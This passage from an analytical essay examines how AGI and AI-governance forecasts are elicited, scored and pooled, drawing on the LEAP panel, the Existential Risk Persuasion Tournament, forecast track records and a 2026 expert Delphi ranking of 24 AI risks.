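The forecaster should therefore give an 18% chance that the panel will say "rapid", almost twice their 10% belief that progress will be rapid. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is also 18% if each panellist has a 90% chance of judging correctly. Possible mistakes by the panel pull answers towards 50%, so a belief of 90% would lead to an answer of 82%, and a belief of 50% would stay the same. An answer of 23% would imply a belief of about 16%.

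When a question asks what share of a panel will choose an answer, the best forecast also depends on the scoring rule. In a simplified version of an example by titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as titotal says it does in LEAP, the best forecast is 35%, the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best forecast is 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

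Probably few panellists did any of this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, with no reminder at the end of what it was about. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted to misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can know which question the panellists thought they were answering.

The institute defended the metaprediction by saying that researchers could score it in 2030, whereas people might argue forever about whether progress had been "rapid". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that it helps separate a stubborn person's own opinion from what the panel will say. He also said that this was one question in a long report, and that each of the report's five main findings had other support. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

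The correction made the description accurate but could not recover what panellists believed about AI progress. As titotal points out, someone who expects the panel to be evenly split may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel, or may think its members will answer at random. To fix this, titotal proposes asking people for their own probability and then asking them to predict the panel's verdict in a separate question, which researchers can score.

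LEAP's 80% forecast for AGI avoids part of this problem because it is the chance that a majority of the panel will decide AGI has arrived, not the share of members who will. The panel could still be wrong, or recognise AGI some time after it arrives.

### The scenarios themselves

Bouchard also criticised the institute for leaving out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A scenario can be the closest of three without coming true, so the chance that "rapid" is the best match may be higher than the chance that AI does everything in the description. One of the report's authors agreed to add the qualification. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which presents a survey that ended in February 2026, has the same problem. Economists gave an average 14% chance that a rapid scenario would most closely match 2030, but the executive summary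 calls this the chance of the scenario "materializing".

Bouchard's third criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus median for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress could only choose "slow". The descriptions may also have made faster progress seem normal to them through anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a figure or example they have just seen.

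The report's author replied that "best matching" allowed for slower worlds, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that respondents could not have found the slow scenario very demanding, because they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that people could just as easily have used a high figure to dismiss the problem, by saying that respondents had seen through the wording. Bouchard is right that the results of one version can't show whether its wording affected them. AI Impacts found effects of wording only because it gave different versions to randomly chosen groups. The report's author said LEAP was also including such tests.

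### Very small probabilities

The largest known wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. When college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

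The "1 in X" form and the examples were introduced together, so these figures don't show which mattered more. Both could have an effect. Percentages make whole numbers from 1 to 100 seem natural and an answer like 0.00001% look odd. The lightning example gives people a comparison, but it may also suggest that the right answer is tiny.

A comparison can change a forecast, as it did for Bouchard, who had put the chance of the rapid scenario, with AI in wide use by the end of 2030, at less than 1 in 10,000. Bouchard then decided that this scenario would be more surprising than being struck by lightning within five years and lowered the upper limit to 1 in 250,000, but admitted to not knowing how to calibrate such small numbers.

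The finding raises doubts about other survey results, including the median chance of 5% that AI researchers give for extinction or something similarly bad. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, gives several reasons to think that most respondents mean roughly what they say. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI had presumably come across other small risks, yet their figures were similar to those of other respondents or slightly higher.

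Grace adds that she knew of only one instance of the effect, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable. These are good reasons not to divide every published estimate by 750,000. They give less reason to think 5% is accurate, since some people may use it to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". A survey could test this by randomly giving researchers one of four versions, which would ask for either a percentage or "1 in X", with or without examples.

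This effect should matter less for most forecasters, because they don't think the chance that AGI comes before governance is ready is tiny. It matters more for people who are almost certain that AGI will come first. An answer of 99% leaves a 1 in 100 chance that governance is ready in time, while 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance, even though the two percentages look almost the same.

### A model question

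A survey could put the race between AGI and governance to forecasters like this:

*Divide 100 points between three outcomes, according to how likely you think each one is: AGI comes first, governance is ready first, or neither happens by December 31, 2045.*

- **AGI:** AGI arrives in the first month in which an AI system, released or not, outperforms skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, by LEAP's standards for performance and cost.
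- **Readiness:** Governance is ready in the first month in which the United States, China and the EU all follow the same binding rules for such systems and admit outside inspectors. Each must also have an authority with the power and staff to stop a company from building or releasing one. Over the previous year, these authorities must have tested every leading model within three months of its completion.
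- **Judge:** An independent panel of 15 specialists in AI testing, regulation and international law decides both dates by majority vote and publishes its reasons by the end of 2046.
- **Deadline:** Only events up to December 31, 2045 count. If only one of the two has happened by then, it came first.
- **Ties:** If both happen in the same month, governance counts as first, because AGI did not come before it.

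The AGI threshold leaves out LEAP's condition that the system be for sale, because governments may need to control a system before its release. The readiness threshold combines the tests of existence, enforcement, pace and common rules. The points for "AGI comes first" cover only the period up to 2045, so they are a minimum for the chance that AGI ever comes first.

Forecasters should also estimate separately how likely the judges are to decide correctly which came first, AGI or ready governance. The organisers could give a random half of the forecasters a version of the question that lists governance before AGI, to see whether the order of the options changes their forecasts.

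Governments could meet every condition a question sets for readiness and still fail to control AGI, because nobody can test their institutions on a system that doesn't exist yet. They might also control it without meeting the conditions, for instance if only American companies could build AGI and the American regulator was strong enough. A broader criterion, such as "able to manage AGI", would cover both cases but leave far more to the discretion of the people judging the answer. They would already know how events had turned out, and might credit governance for a result that was due to luck.

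The date of AGI could also be uncertain if a company kept its system secret. If AGI arrived before governance was ready and the consequences were bad enough, there might be no panel left to announce the result, so the most pessimistic forecasters could never get credit for being right.

The question is also long, and the LEAP survey showed that even a superforecaster can misread a long question. Shorter definitions would make it easier to read, but respondents would then have to rely on their own ideas of AGI and readiness, so two people who gave the same number might be forecasting different events.

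## Who is asked, how answers are pooled, and how past forecasts fared

Two groups can give very different answers to the same carefully worded question. In 2022, AI specialists' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times that of superforecasters. Anyone who uses such a forecast needs to know who gave it, whether they had an incentive to be accurate and how the organisers combined the answers.

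### Surveys and panels

In a one-off survey, researchers draw up a list of people, send them a questionnaire and summarise the replies. Surveys of AI researchers usually start from people who have published at leading conferences. Those who choose to reply may not be typical. Murphy and colleagues point to an early survey in which theoretical AI researchers were more likely than others to answer and more worried about AI. Respondents typically get a fixed payment or nothing, so they earn no more for answering carefully.

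In a Delphi study, experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. Rounds can continue until the answers settle, but many studies, including the 2026 study of 24 AI risks, plan only a few. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or admit a mistake. But the organisers choose whom to invite, only experts with time for several rounds stay to the end, and experts are usually not rewarded for accuracy. Experts may also move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's.

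A repeated panel surveys the same people for years. LEAP's organisers looked for experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, using lists of people such as highly cited authors and contributors to the largest models. These lists grew to about 4,000 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Other experts came from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI and from invitees' recommendations. In total, 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys, 119 of them in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

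The experts who joined were not representative of those invited. About 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk, compared with 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, and the results barely changed. But weighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measured. If the people most worried about AI within each group were more likely to join, the weighted results would still be too pessimistic.

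LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and superforecasters half that, and awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The accuracy prizes use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people expect their best score when they state what they believe. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance then expects an average penalty of 0.09 for answering 10%, 0.10 for answering 0% and 0.13 for answering 30%.

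This incentive is weak when the answer won't be known until 2050. Organisers can instead reward people for predicting the panel's answers, which will be known sooner, but that approach led to the confusion over LEAP's scenario question.

The main advantage of a repeated panel is that it shows whether people have changed their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate how much AI would matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which goes up to 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so new members can't explain the rise. Still, people drop out of panels, and those who remain may be unusually interested in the subject. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between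 the first round and the second.

### Tournaments, markets and workshops

In a forecasting tournament, participants submit probabilities for events with deadlines, update them as news arrives and receive scores when the outcomes are known. People who enjoy forecasting tend to enter, and they compete for prizes and reputation. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

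One response is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. Organisers can calculate these scores immediately, but a high score may reflect familiarity with the group more than knowledge of the future. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

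In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make money by buying, which pushes the price up. The traders are people confident enough to bet, and those who are often wrong run out of money. Manifold uses play money, so its traders compete mainly for status. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading contracts, so Metaculus is not a market.

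Prediction market prices can understate the probability of distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2045 if AGI comes before governance is ready, and a trader gives this a 60% chance. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, the contract is worth only about 28 cents today. Reading that price as a probability would make the risk look less than half as large as the trader thinks it is. Traders also have little reason to bet on a catastrophe if nobody would be left to pay them.

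An expert workshop brings a small group together to discuss questions and forecast the answers. In 2023, Metaculus ran one over two days with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, including AI specialists, policy specialists and Metaculus's professional forecasters. They began with four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that could lead to each, and wrote questions about policies that might affect those developments.

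Workshop participants can clear up misunderstandings more easily than survey respondents can. But the organisers choose who attends, and one confident speaker can influence everyone else. At the 2023 workshop, an average of only five or six people forecast each question, and Metaculus's account mentions no reward for accuracy.

### Weighting experts by test questions

All these procedures usually count everyone equally or adjust for group membership. Cooke's method, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers and the experts don't. It works as follows:

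1. For each test question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
2. The organisers check how often the truth falls where it should. With 20 questions, it should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. An expert whose ranges miss eight times is overconfident.
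3. They also score how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can avoid misses by giving absurdly wide ones.
4. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts with very poor calibration usually get no weight at all.
5. They apply the weights to the experts' answers to the real question.

The organisers still choose the experts, but experts who want their views to count have a reason to be honest about their uncertainty. It is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. Organisers could test AI researchers on recent exam scores and officials on how long past laws took to pass. Neither test would show who can judge whether governments could manage AGI, and none of the main surveys in this field appears to use this method.

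### Three ways to pool the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that AGI comes before governance is ready at 1%, 10% and 60%. The mean is 23.7% and the median is 10%.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the three forecasts become 0.0101, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00168, and its cube root is 0.119. Converting back to a probability gives 0.119 ÷ 1.119, or 10.6%.

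The median and the geometric mean almost agree here, but they respond very differently if one forecaster becomes more extreme:

| Pooling rule | Original forecasts | 60% becomes 99% | 1% becomes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.7% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.6% | 32.5% | 2.5% |

The mean makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which. It also suits questions with several outcomes, such as LEAP's scenario question. But a few high answers can dominate the mean when most people give small probabilities. Murphy and colleagues also cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a forecast that is not well calibrated.

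The median is the safest choice when some respondents may have misread the question or exaggerated, and Murphy and colleagues note that it performs well in many settings. But it leaves out real information, because it stays at 10% no matter how high the most worried forecaster's estimate goes.

The geometric mean of odds is easiest to defend when forecasters have different evidence and have thought carefully about small probabilities. It also handles new evidence consistently. If some news doubles everyone's odds, the three forecasts become 2%, 18.2% and 75%, and the pooled odds double too, giving a probability of 19.2%. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the organisers pool before or after the news. The mean of the new forecasts is 31.7%, but doubling the odds of the old mean gives 38.3%. The geometric mean works badly with careless answers, because a single 0% makes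 the pooled forecast 0% whatever everyone else believes.

Averaging forecasters' probabilities before multiplying them can cause the same error as averaging across the fast and slow worlds. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 90% chance that governance won't be ready by then, while another gives 10% and 30%. If each treats the two as independent, their chances of both are 81% and 3%, which average 42%. Averaging the AGI and governance forecasts separately gives 50% and 60%, which multiply to only 30%. Organisers should therefore let each person combine their own forecasts before pooling, which requires the same people to forecast both AGI and governance.

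A pooled number also doesn't show how much uncertainty is behind it. LEAP asks for ranges on many questions, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers and combined the distributions. The variance, or spread, of the combined distribution is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. Across all such questions, experts' individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%.

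A chart of experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half the variation, as does a detailed forecast from a single expert. For example, when LEAP panellists predicted the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the middle half of their median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Disagreement might account for a larger share of the variation in forecasts of governance readiness, because experts would also differ over what readiness means.

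### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. An open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited anyone interested to answer questions about their views on existential risk, so people who already cared about the subject had the most reason to apply. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

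Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their answers. They could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The medians remained far apart:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
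| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on AI risk, affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 46% |
| Median year for an advanced AI that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The figures for AGI are less reliable than those for catastrophe. According to Hadshar's companion summary on timelines, only nine AI experts forecast the year and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups must have disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived. The teams debated, among other things, whether governments would regulate AI well enough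 to reduce the danger. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore already include forecasts of governance, though participants did not give separate numbers for governance.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They think participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

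The format may have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Live conversations might have changed more minds, so the result is better evidence about this kind of debate than about debate in general.

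The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but experts were closer. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Experts had put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

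On all 38 questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI simply because optimism about technology turned out to be right in that field.

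The tournament offers good evidence that pooling forecasts makes them more accurate. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But individuals did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, and the pooled forecasts did not beat the trend rule either.

### Track records on AI progress

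Most forecasts of AI progress over the past two years have been too slow, although one group did well on technical tests. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
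| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

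The organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and the respondents were far from a cross-section of AI experts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecasts were still much more accurate than those of LEAP's carefully recruited panel. In 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that AI would score 75% by 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

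That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

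AI's progress in mathematics surprised most forecasters. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in the spring of 2026.

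Todd chose which forecasts to compare and is one of the forecasters, so the comparison is not neutral. But it includes Todd's own mistakes, and many of the misses are too large for the choice of examples to explain. Most of the forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

The errors therefore don't show how far anyone should move their date for AGI. Someone who underestimated exam scores might reasonably expect AGI sooner, or decide that high scores matter less than they had thought. The forecasts for 2025 don't settle this either, since Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

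A period of rapid progress makes optimists look skilful. If progress slowed in 2027, the same people might be wrong by just as much in the other direction. Todd, whose forecasts were too slow, explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd chose numbers between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the evidence at the time, even though the faster trend continued.

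### Track records on governance

Few forecasts about AI governance have come due, and those that have are often hard to score. The 2023 workshop offers some of the best examples. Participants concluded that there was only a low likelihood of "meaningful" US policy action on AI before 2027, by which they meant action that non-trivially reduces existential risk. They also made more specific forecasts, which are easier to compare with events up to early December 2026:

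| Forecast made in 2023 | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | 15% | President Biden ordered this in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| The US limits the computing power used in training by 2027 | 15% | No such limit appears to be in force |
| The US restricts models' access to their own programming interfaces by 2027, to prevent self-improvement | 7% | No such rule appears to be in force |
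| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in May 2024 |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No. Kamala Harris mentioned it only in passing |

The May 2024 commitment came at a summit in Seoul, where companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed level. Whether that counts depends on how much a conditional promise constrains them. Biden's order is also hard to judge, because its requirement didn't last.

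The participants' pessimism looks broadly reasonable. Their forecasts for three US rules, if independent, implied a 67% chance that none would come about (85% × 85% × 93%), and one arguably did. But this is a weak test of skill, because most proposed policies never become law. Someone who knew nothing about AI and gave every proposal a 10% chance would have done about as well.

The broader claim about meaningful action is harder to judge. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI also gave the authorities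 details of the partners, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). Nobody can measure whether either step reduced existential risk, so reasonable judges could score the workshop's main conclusion differently.

The GPT-5.6 case is also relevant to LEAP's forecast of a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release by 2028. The panel's survey closed on June 10, and OpenAI announced the limited release on June 26. Unlike the directive against Anthropic, the limit applied before the public could use the model. But it followed a request, and the underlying executive order asked companies to submit their models voluntarily. If a restriction has to be legally binding, the case probably doesn't count. The Forecasting Research Institute said in its survey report that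 it would watch news about GPT-5.6 to see whether the government's actions met the criterion.

Even if it counts, one early event can't show that the panel was badly calibrated. It does suggest that governments can move faster than forecasters expect when they already have the powers they need or can persuade a company to cooperate. Forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake about political attention. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, and their 40% chance of a serious discussion of AI in the presidential debates looks too high in hindsight. These are only a few cases, but they are a reason not to use public concern to predict how soon governments will act.

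Some of the workshop's most useful forecasts may never be scored. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if AI caused a moderate catastrophe first. Nobody can check the 30% unless such a catastrophe happens. The same is true of many forecasts of how governments would respond to a shock, which strongly affect estimates of the chance that governance will be ready in time.

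### Why skill may not carry over

People who forecast AI progress well often do so by extending trends in frequent measurements of models' abilities, computing power and company revenue. This skill is little help in forecasting governance readiness, which has no comparable measure and can change suddenly. Legislation can stall for years and then pass within weeks of a scandal, and a new president can cancel a policy in a day.

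Most superforecasters proved their ability on questions about international politics. That experience might make them better suited to forecasting governance, but those questions usually had answers within a year or two, and governance readiness may be decades away. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so picking out the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the disagreement.

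Sarma and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as a calibration problem. AGI is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's exam scores may be poorly calibrated on vague events decades away. There is also no evidence about how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the field relative to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

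Forecasters have more confidence in the direction of change than in any particular date, because surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier arrival of AGI. But people at forecasting organisations and AI companies often know one another and respond to similar incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. No question about readiness has been asked repeatedly, so nobody can tell whether experts expect governance to be ready sooner than they did a few years ago.

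Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies began to plan around it because any that fell behind would lose to competitors, and their planning helped keep it true. Predictions that AGI is near may similarly attract money and talent that bring it nearer. They may also prompt governments to get ready sooner.

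A forecast of whether AGI will arrive before governance is ready could help make itself false. Suppose a respected panel gives an 80% chance that AGI comes first, and the warning persuades the United States and China to agree on inspections in time. The panel would get a poor score for what may have been an accurate and useful forecast. Organisers could partly avoid this by also asking for the probability if governments do no more than they have already planned. But if governments then did more, nobody could score that forecast.

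## How experts ranked 24 AI risks in the 2026 Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks might do by 2030. The risks include governance failure, in which rules and oversight do not keep pace with AI, and competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to build it. The experts were not asked whether AGI would arrive before governance was ready.

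### How the study worked

The 24 risks come from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They range from toxic content and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work, such as AI governance or risk research, or at least three substantial research contributions. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the results.

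The researchers invited 826 people who were in their database or recommended by other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, the form was pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

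Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so each risk had a different group of raters. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Governance failure had 155 raters and competitive dynamics had 68.

### How 100 points became a ranking

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophic harm.

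Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to rate severity by whichever kind of harm reached the highest level. A loss of over $100 billion therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died.

Some experts thought this threshold was easy to reach. One pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries being out of work for a year would count as "catastrophic" even if society as a whole were flourishing. Others treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion over five years, and one of them believed that AI scams already cost more than that. A 20% chance of catastrophe in this study therefore includes outcomes with large economic losses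 but fewer than a million deaths.

Experts divided their points once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring experts on particular figures, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

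To rank the risks by severity, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and averaged them, weighting each level by its share of the points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points across the five levels. Multiplying each level's number by its share gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

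Risks with the same average can have very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one risk has a 60% chance of substantial harm, 30% of severe harm and 10% of catastrophe, while another has chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 20% across the five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Both average 3.5, but the second is twice as likely to be catastrophic. The average also treats every step on the scale as equal. Going from severe to catastrophic counts the same as going from negligible to minor, even though the first step could mean a million deaths and the second a few broken bones.

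### Three rankings from one panel

These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 26.8% |
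| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Outside the top five |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI with the wrong goals. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under either heading. Power centralisation means AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands. False information covers errors that AI spreads unintentionally, while deliberate propaganda is a separate risk.

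The five risks are almost tied on mean severity, with 0.05 points between first and fifth. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals overlap a good deal, so another panel of similar experts could easily have ranked them differently. The intervals show how much the averages might vary between such panels, not how likely the experts are to be right.

Competitive dynamics ties for first on average severity, but experts gave three of the other risks a higher chance of catastrophe. Since its average matches that of dangerous capabilities, experts must have expected somewhat worse harm from competitive dynamics in the cases that fell short of catastrophe. A government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore rank competitive dynamics lower than one that wants to reduce harm in general.

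The third ranking comes from a separate question, in which all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralisation second. Disinformation and influence came third, chosen by 22.1% of them, followed by dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality", in which people no longer agree on basic facts, at 21.6% each. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them, and the top risk got only about twice that.

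Overreliance, which means trusting AI too much or becoming dependent on it, ranked 8th by concern but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may worry about things that the severity scale misses. One expert who chose overreliance had looked for risks that would be hard to reverse and left out those that governments and companies would probably soon reduce, such as privacy breaches. The severity ratings covered only five years, so they give little weight to harm that lasts for decades. The two rankings also come from different groups, because only people who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity.

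The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and the risks are not independent, since a single AI-assisted pandemic could count under several headings. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

### Governance failure

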